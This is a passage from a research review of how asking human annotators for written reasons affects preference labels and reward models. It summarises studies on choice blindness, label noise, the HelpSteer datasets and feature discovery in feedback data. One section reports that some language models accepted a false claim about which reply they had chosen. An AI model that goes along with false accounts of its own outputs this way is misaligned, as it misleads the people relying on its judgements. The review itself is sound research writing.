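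The swaps reveal a weakness in using reasons to check labels. Suppose an annotator prefers Answer A, the kind one, in the deposit example but accidentally clicks B. On the next page, the annotator sees B displayed as the preferred answer and has to explain why. If the annotator writes "it sets out the legal steps in order", an auditor will see that the reason fits the label and will probably approve both. A reason that fits the label is therefore poor evidence that the annotator meant to pick that answer. Keeping both answers on the screen should make such slips easier to catch, although Wu did not test this.

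Language models, which some developers use in place of annotators, can also accept a false account of what they chose. Wu had 15 models choose between two replies, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Acceptance rose significantly for four models when their first answer had contained only the choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A reason written with the original choice can therefore help expose a later mix-up, at least when the model can reread it. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

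### Corrupting labels by computer

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how much wrong labels would damage a reward model. Wu simulated the errors by reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on each version of the data and tested them on other comparisons from the same dataset.

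The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the small model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, it halved when about 33% were wrong.

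The Bradley–Terry model shows why the gap can shrink while accuracy barely changes. If a share s of labels is reversed at random and a proportion p of annotators really prefer A, the proportion of labels favouring A becomes:

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

In the deposit example, 73% of annotators prefer A, which gives a gap of 0.99 between the scores.

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Gap between the scores |
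|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 68.4% | 0.77 |
| 30% | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Wrong labels narrow the gap between the two answers' scores, but answer A keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it barely reflects the narrowing. With limited data, a smaller gap also makes it more likely that chance will put the wrong answer ahead.

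The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps between the two answers and, in another version, the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close comparisons changed the small model's preferred answer in 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose among chatbot answers. For each of 200 requests, a chatbot wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the one that the damaged model scored highest. With half the labels reversed, the picks were unsurprisingly no better than random ones, since the labels no longer contained any information about which answer people preferred. More worryingly, the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the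 answers were improving.

None of these figures shows how many labels would change if annotators were asked for reasons, or which ones. Wu justifies the focus on close comparisons by arguing that they are the most vulnerable to choice blindness, but the evidence for this comes from the language models. The human evidence is mixed. Shoppers noticed more swaps when they had liked one jam much better than the other, but this was not true of tea. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, people who had already caught one swap were more likely to catch another if they had been certain of their choice.

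Random reversals also distort the result less than switches towards the answer that is easier to defend. In the deposit example, A would still be ahead of B with a 30% random error rate. But if 30 of the 73 people who prefer A switched to B, B would win with 57%.

### Effects on later preferences

An annotator who has just written "I prefer thorough answers" may give thoroughness more weight in the next comparison. Many older experiments seemed to show that merely choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated equally, and rated everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's rating fell.

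Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain a flaw in this design that Chen and Risen had identified. Suppose someone's real liking for one poster is 7.3 and for another 6.7, but they rate both 7. They will probably choose the first poster, because they like it slightly more. When they rate the posters again, the new ratings will vary randomly, but on average they will be closer to 7.3 and 6.7. The person will then seem to like the chosen poster more than before and the other one less, although their real liking for both has not changed.

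In four experiments that dealt with this problem, the average effect of choosing was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. Izuma and Murayama conclude that choosing does change preferences, but much less than researchers had thought.

Swap experiments can avoid the flaw. A person's choice is equally good evidence of their real preference whether or not the experimenter swaps it afterwards. If the experimenter selects which choices to swap at random, any difference in later ratings must come from what happened after the choice.

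Taya and colleagues used this design to compare three kinds of trial. Their participants chose between 20 pairs of faces and typed a reason for ten of the choices, five of which the computer had swapped. About six minutes after choosing, they rated every face on its own, and 25 of them rated the faces again online about two weeks later. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had originally chosen than the other one, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

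| What followed the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explanation of the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explanation of a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, people's ratings moved towards whichever face they had just defended. They still preferred their original choice on average, even after a swap. Two weeks later, the three kinds of trial no longer differed detectably, though with only 25 people the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

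Giving a reason may not have caused the change in ratings. When participants had to explain a choice, they also saw one of the faces again, while trials without an explanation ended right after the choice. Participants may have come to like a face because they believed they had chosen it, because they had searched it for good points, or because it had become familiar. Time spent looking at a face was unrelated to the change, which is some evidence against familiarity. Telling the other two possibilities apart would require trials in which participants see their supposed choice again without explaining it.

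Strandberg and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of their answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Both groups' attitudes moved towards the altered answers, but the group that gave arguments shifted considerably more, and the shift was still present a week later. This is the best evidence that giving reasons can increase the shift, because both groups saw the false answers.

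The effect on later choices is less consistent. When Vogel and colleagues had people choose again between some of the same faces, an ordinary swap had no significant effect on the second choice. When the computer had dragged the cursor and people had then rejected the face they originally wanted, their odds of picking it again were about 2.6 times lower, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1).

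Annotators normally justify a choice they really made, so the most relevant figures are Taya and colleagues' 0.91 for explained choices and 0.68 for unexplained ones. If preferences between chatbot answers behave similarly, writing a reason could briefly strengthen the preference. That would not change the label already saved, but if the annotator later judged the same answers again, the second label would seem to confirm the first partly because the annotator had justified it.

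A more serious risk is that giving a reason for one label affects how annotators label other answers. These experiments did not test that, because people rated the same faces or answered the same political questions again. Someone who defends choosing a face by citing its dark hair may not go on to prefer other dark-haired faces. To test for this effect, a developer could ask half the annotators for a reason after each of their first 50 labels, then have everyone label another 50 pairs without giving reasons. If the two groups' later labels differed, giving reasons would have affected their judgements of new pairs.

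### When people know why they chose

Choice blindness experiments are designed to detect explanations that cannot be true, so they give little idea of how accurate ordinary explanations are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured accuracy directly. Participants chose between two homes to rent 100 times. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which varied from one choice to the next. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, estimated from the choices.

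The reported and estimated weights matched closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without the people who used only one attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used a shortcut: between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

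Nisbett and Wilson's account implies that an outsider can guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can report them. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them to estimate the weights accurately. The participants' own reports were better, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The participants seem to have known something about their choices that an observer could not work out from the choices alone. The 147 decision scientists whom Morris and colleagues asked predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, about half the real figure.

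These results are consistent with the swap experiments. A person may know that location matters more to them than kitchens and still be mistaken about why they picked a particular home. Similarly, an annotator might accurately report a general preference for short answers while giving a false reason for a single label. Developers could therefore ask annotators at the end of a session how much weight they gave to accuracy, warmth and length, then compare the answers with the pattern in their labels.

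Annotators may find this harder than people choosing homes did. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of separate attributes with clear values, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A chatbot's reply does not come with a score for warmth, so annotators have to find the relevant qualities before they can weigh them. Individuals' accuracy in the study also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not predict who would do well. People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

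A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge in choices about food. In the study, 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. The top-ranked attribute matched the one that their choices suggested was most important for only 12.9% of participants. Random guessing would give a match about 11% of the time. However, 27 choices provide much less information about nine weights than the 100 choices in the home studies, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in estimating which attributes had most influenced the choices.

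## Trials of written reasons in data annotation

Psychologists have mostly studied choices between things like faces, posters and homes. Researchers who collect labels for search engines and language software have run comparisons closer to chatbot annotation, in which only some annotators have to support their labels. Most of these tasks have an answer key, so the results can show whether required reasons make labels more accurate, but not whether they would change someone's preference between two chatbot answers. A brief search found no randomised trial of that question from 2025 or 2026, which is only weak evidence that nobody has run one.

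### Copying a passage to support a rating

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgements from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read a web page and rated its relevance to a search topic on a four-point scale, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers gave only the rating; in another, they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers compared the ratings with official ones from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines.

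Workers' ratings were more accurate when they had to copy a passage, even though the researchers ignored the passages when measuring accuracy. The ratings without passages were already slightly better than those in an earlier study, which were 80% to 82% accurate, so the baseline was not unusually poor.

Copying a passage took little extra time for workers who had done at least 20 tasks. They averaged 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without. However, people who found copying slow or tedious may have stopped before their twentieth task, so the difference may understate the extra time a typical worker would need. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the research, describes a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues in which giving reasons doubled the time. In that study, one of the researchers and two students had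 to highlight the most important words and phrases in film reviews.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest several explanations for the improvement. Having to support a rating may make workers think harder about it. Finding plausible support for a random rating may take as much effort as doing the job properly, and workers may worry that someone will check. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They accepted anyone who wanted to work and used no hidden test questions, so the passages may have helped mainly by discouraging careless clicking. If so, a developer who already screens and trains annotators would gain less from requiring them.

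The task also suits written support unusually well. Kutlu and colleagues compare this kind of task to *Where's Waldo?*, the picture books in which readers search a crowd for one character. The worker looks for something that makes the page relevant, and the passage they copy shows that they found it. An annotator could likewise copy a wrong date from a chatbot's answer. But when Answer A in the deposit example leaves out a legal step, there is no passage to copy, and its kindness may come from the whole reply rather than any one passage.

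Kutlu and colleagues asked workers to copy passages from the page rather than write free text, because software can check whether a passage appears on the page and compare it with other workers' passages. Alonso had earlier found that requiring open-ended comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to remove automatically.

In a pilot study of 70 pages, the crowd's ratings agreed with those of a researcher who judged the pages blindly, but neither agreed with the official TREC ratings. McDonnell and colleagues never found out why and used a different TREC collection for the main study. They think they might have found the reason if the official judges had left supporting passages. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later collected about 25,000 judgements with the same approach for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), partly to study why people disagree about relevance.

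Requiring reasons does not always make annotators agree more. In *ER-Test* (2022), a project on training language models with human explanations, Mechanical Turk workers gave a label, an explanation or both. Agreement on the labels was measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.74 without explanations and 0.70 with them. The difference is small, and the researchers were mainly interested in how long the work took. They had also removed workers who submitted empty or careless responses, so the comparison could not show whether asking for explanations discourages careless work.

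The workers received 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with an explanation. At those rates, $35,000 would buy 100,000 labels with explanations or 140,000 without.

### Reading someone else's reasons

A written reason can help another person check a label. In a third version of the relevance task, one worker rated the page and copied a passage, and a second worker confirmed or corrected the rating. McDonnell and colleagues found that this improved the ratings further without adding workers or raising the cost. In *Cicero* (2018), a crowdsourcing system, workers exchange arguments over several turns to make labels more accurate. These methods make sense when evidence can show that one worker is wrong. But when two people prefer different answers, the more persuasive person may talk the other out of a legitimate preference.

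A reason can change a reader's judgement even if it contains no new evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate the plausibility of the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Half the questions were about social situations and half about general common sense. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer.

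One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that it is private and quiet. The argument against was that people often share their homes, so a bedroom might not be private. The table shows the average ratings.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
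| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Common sense, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Common sense, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating. Arguments for an answer raised its rating if the answer was wrong but, oddly, lowered it if the answer was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can make people question how certain it is.

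The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of these changes may reflect differences between the two groups of raters. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't have this problem, and there the average rating differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Annotators might react differently when choosing between chatbot answers, or when a colleague rather than an AI model wrote the reasons. Still, someone who reads another annotator's reason before choosing is no longer giving an independent label.

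### How the HelpSteer datasets collect reasons

Nvidia has published two large preference datasets with written reasons. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid, and explained their preference. Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences.

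The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the final preference (0.90). When the scores were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison added information. But since everyone scored the answers before choosing, we can't tell whether the scoring weakened their preferences, as it seems to have done in Wilson and Schooler's course study.

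For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues required much more writing. Annotators had to explain each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer, and their preference in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines treat the longer explanations as part of the scoring, so annotators probably wrote most of them before choosing. The short reason at the end is therefore a poor guide to how much written justification could have influenced the choice.

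Annotators also had to keep their preferences consistent with their helpfulness scores. They could call an answer slightly better only if the scores differed by at most one point, and much better only if they differed by at least two. An annotator who scored Answer B two points above Answer A but still preferred A when comparing them would have to revise the scores or give up the preference.

HelpSteer3-Preference combines its required text with 12 checkboxes, covering problems such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing. None of the boxes is for a strength. In the deposit example, an annotator could tick "Key information is missing" for Answer A but would find no box for its kindness. (The question would probably not have made it into the dataset, because annotators had to skip requests for legal advice.)

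Xi, Shi and colleagues (2025) also combined tags with short written reasons, for comparisons of slide presentations in *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis*. Their tags include logical clarity and faults such as overflowing text. Tags are easier to count than free text, but an annotator who sees "text overflow" on a list may start looking for it.

The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines also require annotators to begin with a set sentence naming the better answer, and to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that". These rules make the reasons easier for software to process, but they would probably exclude "it felt cold to me". An annotator who had that impression would need to turn it into a specific claim about the text, which on Timothy Wilson's account could shift their preference.

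### What annotators mention

Reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference average 483 characters, compared with 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the later dataset's length limit. They also counted, for each of the five qualities that annotators scored, how many reasons contained at least one word linked to it.

| Quality | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
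|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method of counting. With the same list of words, the paper on HelpSteer2-Preference gives only 12.9% for correctness in that dataset. When the researchers had a language model classify the reasons instead, it found correctness in 61.4% and helpfulness in 77.5%. Shorter reasons also leave room for fewer considerations, so the lower figures for HelpSteer3-Preference don't mean that its annotators cared less about correctness.

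The instructions seem to have influenced what annotators wrote. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0% of the reasons for code, compared with 31.3% for general requests. Wang and colleagues think this is because they had asked the code annotators to check for enough comments. The instruction may have changed what those annotators valued, or only what they thought they should mention.

Very few reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference concerned tone. The language model classified 5.9% of them as discussing any stylistic quality, 1.4% as discussing friendliness and 0.5% as discussing empathy. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators followed the guidance to focus on substance. But they also cite earlier research in which stylistic qualities and flattery substantially influenced people's judgements. Annotators may therefore have responded to a friendly tone without mentioning it, either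 because they didn't notice its effect or because the guidelines led them to think it was a poor reason.

The order of the answers poses a similar problem. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that better models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators were swayed by whichever answer they read last. As with the stockings, the written reasons are unlikely to show which explanation is right, but reversing the order for some annotators could.

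### Throwing out labels because of their reasons

Asking for reasons can change a dataset without changing anyone's mind if developers discard labels whose reasons look weak. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators pick the kind Answer A and 27 pick the thorough Answer B. A reviewer rejects 30% of the labels for A because the reasons are vague, such as "just sounds kinder", but only 5% of the labels for B. About 51 labels for A and 26 for B remain, so A's share falls from 73% to 67%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from 0.99 to 0.69. Rejecting the same proportion of labels for each answer would leave the gap unchanged.

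The published procedures for the HelpSteer datasets remove labels when annotators disagree, not when their reasons are poor. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three preferences closest to one another, discarding the comparison if even those were too far apart. HelpSteer2-Preference also left out comparisons with an average preference close to zero. These steps raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing disagreement always raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are better.

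This procedure can still favour choices that are easy to defend. Suppose three annotators prefer Answer B for its legal steps and two prefer Answer A for its tone. The three labels for B are the closest together, so the developer keeps them and drops the other two. The dataset then records a clear preference for B, although the annotators were almost evenly split. If having to give reasons had moved just one of the three from A to B, it would have reversed the recorded preference.

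Wang and colleagues removed 7.6% of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference because the annotators never said which answer was better. Some had written that the two answers were equally good, which the form did not let them record. Wang and colleagues kept the preference labels, but without these reasons the annotators seem more decisive than they were.

Other projects have made acceptance of annotators' work depend on the reasons they write. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of how features such as length, jargon and flattery affect preferences, told participants that submissions without enough detail or care "cannot be accepted". The warning should discourage careless answers, but it may also have made participants more critical of jargon and flattery than ordinary users would be.

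Reviewers can also influence annotators without rejecting their work. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), 15 experienced annotators compared chatbot answers on five criteria and explained each judgement. A team leader checked the annotations by hand and exchanged feedback with the annotators. Feedback can correct misunderstandings, but annotators also learn from it which explanations the leader finds convincing.

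In the relevance study, McDonnell and colleagues found that ratings improved when they excluded judgements whose copied passages had little in common with those other workers copied. This filter works if accurate workers tend to find the same evidence. If it were used on preferences, it could remove an annotator who picked a reply because it was comforting, while everyone else chose based on the facts.

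### Choosing how to collect reasons

The table compares five ways of collecting reasons.

| Method | What it could disturb | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reason before the choice | The choice, if the annotator goes with whatever was easiest to write | Annotators may notice errors before choosing |
| Choice first, then locked | Later choices, once annotators expect to explain them | The reason cannot change the saved label |
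| Choice first, but editable | The choice, if the annotator changes it to fit the reason | Annotators can correct mistakes |
| Reasons from other annotators | The accuracy of the reasons as a record of why the first annotator chose | The first annotator never has to explain |
| Reasons on a random subset | The labels in the subset, and others if annotators expect to be asked | The developer can measure the effect |

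Asking for reasons first makes most sense when the label should depend on evidence. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), annotators read a claim and five pieces of evidence, marked the important words in each, and then labelled the claim and explained their decision. The researchers had planned to use crowdworkers, but the task and its software were too difficult to set up that way, so they used two students and a member of the team.

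Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before choosing, as one possible remedy for unstable preferences. Wu has not tested this, and annotators might settle on whichever criteria are easy to state.

Locking the choice before annotators write their reasons prevents the writing from changing the label, but it also preserves accidental clicks. A developer could let annotators report a mistake without overwriting the original choice. If the form stays editable, saving both the first click and the final choice would show how often people change their minds while writing, but not how many had already considered the reason they would have to write when they first chose.

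Collecting reasons from other people keeps the original annotators' task unchanged, but the new reasons are guesses. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, cite research showing that people make errors when explaining others' choices. They avoided this problem by having 744 people highlight evidence for their own labels. They also found systematic disagreements between annotators of different ages and ethnicities, so the reasons a developer collects may depend on which annotators it asks.

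Asking for reasons on a random subset is the only one of these methods designed to show whether doing so changes the labels. Each annotator should either always or never give reasons, because the effect of writing one may carry over to the next comparison. A developer would need about 520 independent labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support for Answer A from 73% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number would be higher if each person supplied many labels, since one person's choices tend to resemble one another. A total of 1,040 labels would be less than 1% of a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has at least three labels for each of its 40,000 comparisons.

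## What a label without a reason leaves undetermined

If asking annotators for written reasons changes their labels, a developer could stop asking. A small example shows what the dataset might then lack.

### Longer or more accurate

Suppose an annotator compares three pairs of answers about renting a flat, and each time picks the answer that is both longer and more accurate. The developer considers two scores that might explain these picks. The length score gives an answer one point for every 100 words, and the accuracy score takes off one point for every factual error. The table shows the chance of picking the longer answer under each score, using the Bradley–Terry model. It includes a fourth pair that nobody has labelled yet.

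| Pair | Extra words in the longer answer | Errors in the longer answer, compared with the other | Chance under the length score | Chance under the accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 fewer | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 200 | 1 fewer | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 fewer | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 1 more | 73% | 27% |

The total penalty for the three recorded picks is 0.75 under both scores, so the labels give the developer no grounds for choosing one score over the other. But the two scores rank the fourth pair differently. A chatbot trained on the length score would learn to pad its answers, while one trained on the accuracy score would learn to avoid errors.

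A label for the fourth pair would help distinguish the length score from the accuracy score, but more pairs like the first three would not. Labels from many annotators for each of the first two pairs would also help, because the length score predicts more agreement on pair 2 and the accuracy score predicts more on pair 1. The information is therefore missing partly because of which answers the developer chose to compare. However, a developer can only look for pairs that separate length from accuracy after thinking of both, whereas an annotator who writes a reason can mention a quality the developer had not thought of.

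A single reason, such as "the other answer gets the deadline wrong", is enough to decide between the scores if it is why the annotator chose as they did. If they chose by length instead, the reason is a confabulation and points the developer to the wrong score.

Some invented figures illustrate how informative a reason can be. Suppose the developer thinks length and accuracy are equally likely explanations for a choice, and every annotator cites one or the other. Of those who choose by accuracy, 90% say so. If only 10% of those who choose by length also cite accuracy, a reason citing accuracy raises the probability that the annotator chose by accuracy from 50% to 90%. If 60% of them cite accuracy, because it sounds like a better reason, the probability rises only to 60%. In that case a reason citing length is more informative. It makes length 80% likely, because few people who chose by accuracy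 would cite length.

### Two annotators who choose alike

Suppose that one annotator always follows the length score and another always follows the accuracy score. They agree on the first three pairs, so a developer who checks their agreement there finds nothing wrong. They disagree on the fourth pair, and a reward model that fits both labels gives the two answers equal scores, although neither annotator thinks they are equally good.

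Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe such choices as depending on an unstated context in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. A scientist who asks why the sky is blue might want an answer about light from the sun, while a five-year-old might do better with one that begins by imagining a flashlight. An annotator has to guess what kind of person asked, and the label does not record the guess.

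To test how much missing context matters, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which a stated context determines the better answer and another context reverses the preference. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours an essay with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours an essay about the food industry. A reward model given no criterion matched the correct labels 51% of the time, close to chance. The same model reached 86.7% when given the criterion, and a version the researchers trained to use context reached 98.5%.

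The 51% results from the design, since every preference had a matching reversal. The researchers also made the examples easy to judge with the context. The figures therefore show that a label can be meaningless without its context, but not how often this happens in ordinary datasets. The contexts were also ready-made criteria, which are clearer than most reasons annotators write.

Pitis and colleagues also found that a model could infer a user's profile well from as few as 16 to 32 of their choices. This suggests that a developer can recover some of the missing context without asking for reasons, as long as the dataset records who made each choice and the person's outlook stays the same across choices.

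### Finding patterns in the labels

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a three-step method for finding out what a dataset's annotators tend to prefer without deciding in advance what to look for.

The researchers use a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from a few active features. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair of answers. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

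At this point a feature is only a number, so a language model reads five pairs with large values for it and writes a short description of how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". A second model, using only that description, marks which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Only the last step uses the annotators' choices. It estimates how strongly each feature predicts them, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model, here written σ:

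P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

β measures how much the feature matters when length stays the same. In Community Alignment, for example, the feature for writing in prose rather than lists has an average β of −0.37. If an annotator would otherwise be equally likely to pick either answer, raising this feature by one standard deviation in one answer lowers the chance of picking that answer to about 41%.

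Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers. The table shows some of the patterns they found, each with the change in how often an answer wins after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
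| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps rather than a change of mindset | +17 |
| Anthropic's dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features predict choices fairly well, but this varies by dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.67 across five datasets, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the full text. On LMArena the two were almost equal (0.70 and 0.72). On Anthropic's dataset the features reached only 0.59 and the reward model 0.79, so the features did not capture most of what made those choices predictable.

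Developers can use such patterns without knowing anyone's reasons. A reward model trained on LMArena's labels scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 labels that favoured harmful answers over refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, and the model did no worse on other tests. But the labels do not show whether the voters wanted the harmful content or only disliked how the chatbot refused, which a developer would need to know to write better refusals.

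An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices in individual pairs, then groups the principles and tests them on the data. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods themselves, using the ten leading features from each on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. They found the methods complementary, since the older one tends to produce broader principles, such as answering the question directly. Feedback Forensics, a related toolkit, uses a language model to mark which answer shows more of a given trait, then compares these marks with the choices.

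### Why a pattern is not a reason

The 34-point drop for sustainability probably reflects a dislike of answers that wandered off the subject, rather than indifference to the environment among Community Alignment's annotators. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The labels alone don't distinguish between these explanations, and a reward model trained on them could still learn to score environmental advice lower when a user wants it. A few reasons such as "I didn't ask about eco-friendly hotels" would have revealed the problem sooner.

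Even a pattern that reflects a real cause explains little about individual choices. In LMArena, the 19-point effect of formatting means that, if the answers are otherwise evenly matched, a formatted answer wins about 60 of 100 comparisons instead of about 50. The formatting may therefore have decided only ten of the 60 choices, and the labels do not show which ten. Movva and colleagues also caution that their features may only correlate with whatever influenced the annotators.

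Their method would not settle the example of length and accuracy either. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Controlling for length also works only if the dataset contains enough pairs in which the longer response does not also have more of the other quality.

A dataset that records who made each choice can at least show that people differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although the group as a whole prefers lists. But an annotator's preference is only a general tendency, and someone who usually prefers paragraphs may pick a list because it contains better advice.

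The researchers also compared their features with 5,000 explanations written by Community Alignment's annotators. A language model classified 60.4% of the explanations as matching at least one of the four features active in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those inactive in the pair. One annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, which matched the feature for lists.

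This suggests that the explanations usually mention real differences between the answers. It is weaker evidence that they give the true cause of the choice, since an annotator who confabulates by describing the chosen answer would also tend to mention something distinctive about it. The explanations that didn't match may be vague or mistaken, but some may contain information that the features don't capture.

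### Signals that need no words

Developers can also learn about a choice from how the annotator made it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people read while they compared answers from Anthropic's dataset. The text was blurred, and the 300 participants had to move the mouse over it to read it. Each participant judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

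In 54% of trials, participants reread something, most often the answer they later chose. They tended to skip the ends of answers, and skipped more words in the answer they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). They often seem to have decided before reaching the end.

Records of what annotators read can rule out some reasons. If an annotator writes that an answer gets the deadline wrong but never uncovered the sentence with the deadline, that error cannot have caused the choice. The records cannot confirm a reason, because someone can read a sentence without being influenced by it. People may also return to an answer after deciding, to check that they are happy with it. Of the participants who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last.

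The records also give some idea of which labels are uncertain. Participants who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the answers, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Those who agreed were more likely to re-read something. These group differences are too small to show whether any one label is reliable, and participants read through a small moving window, which is not how people normally read.

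After each choice, participants picked a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. Those who gave the same reason were not significantly more likely to agree on the answer (p = 0.055). A developer who collected reasons alongside reading records could check, for instance, whether people who say "more accurate" have read both answers closely enough to judge accuracy.

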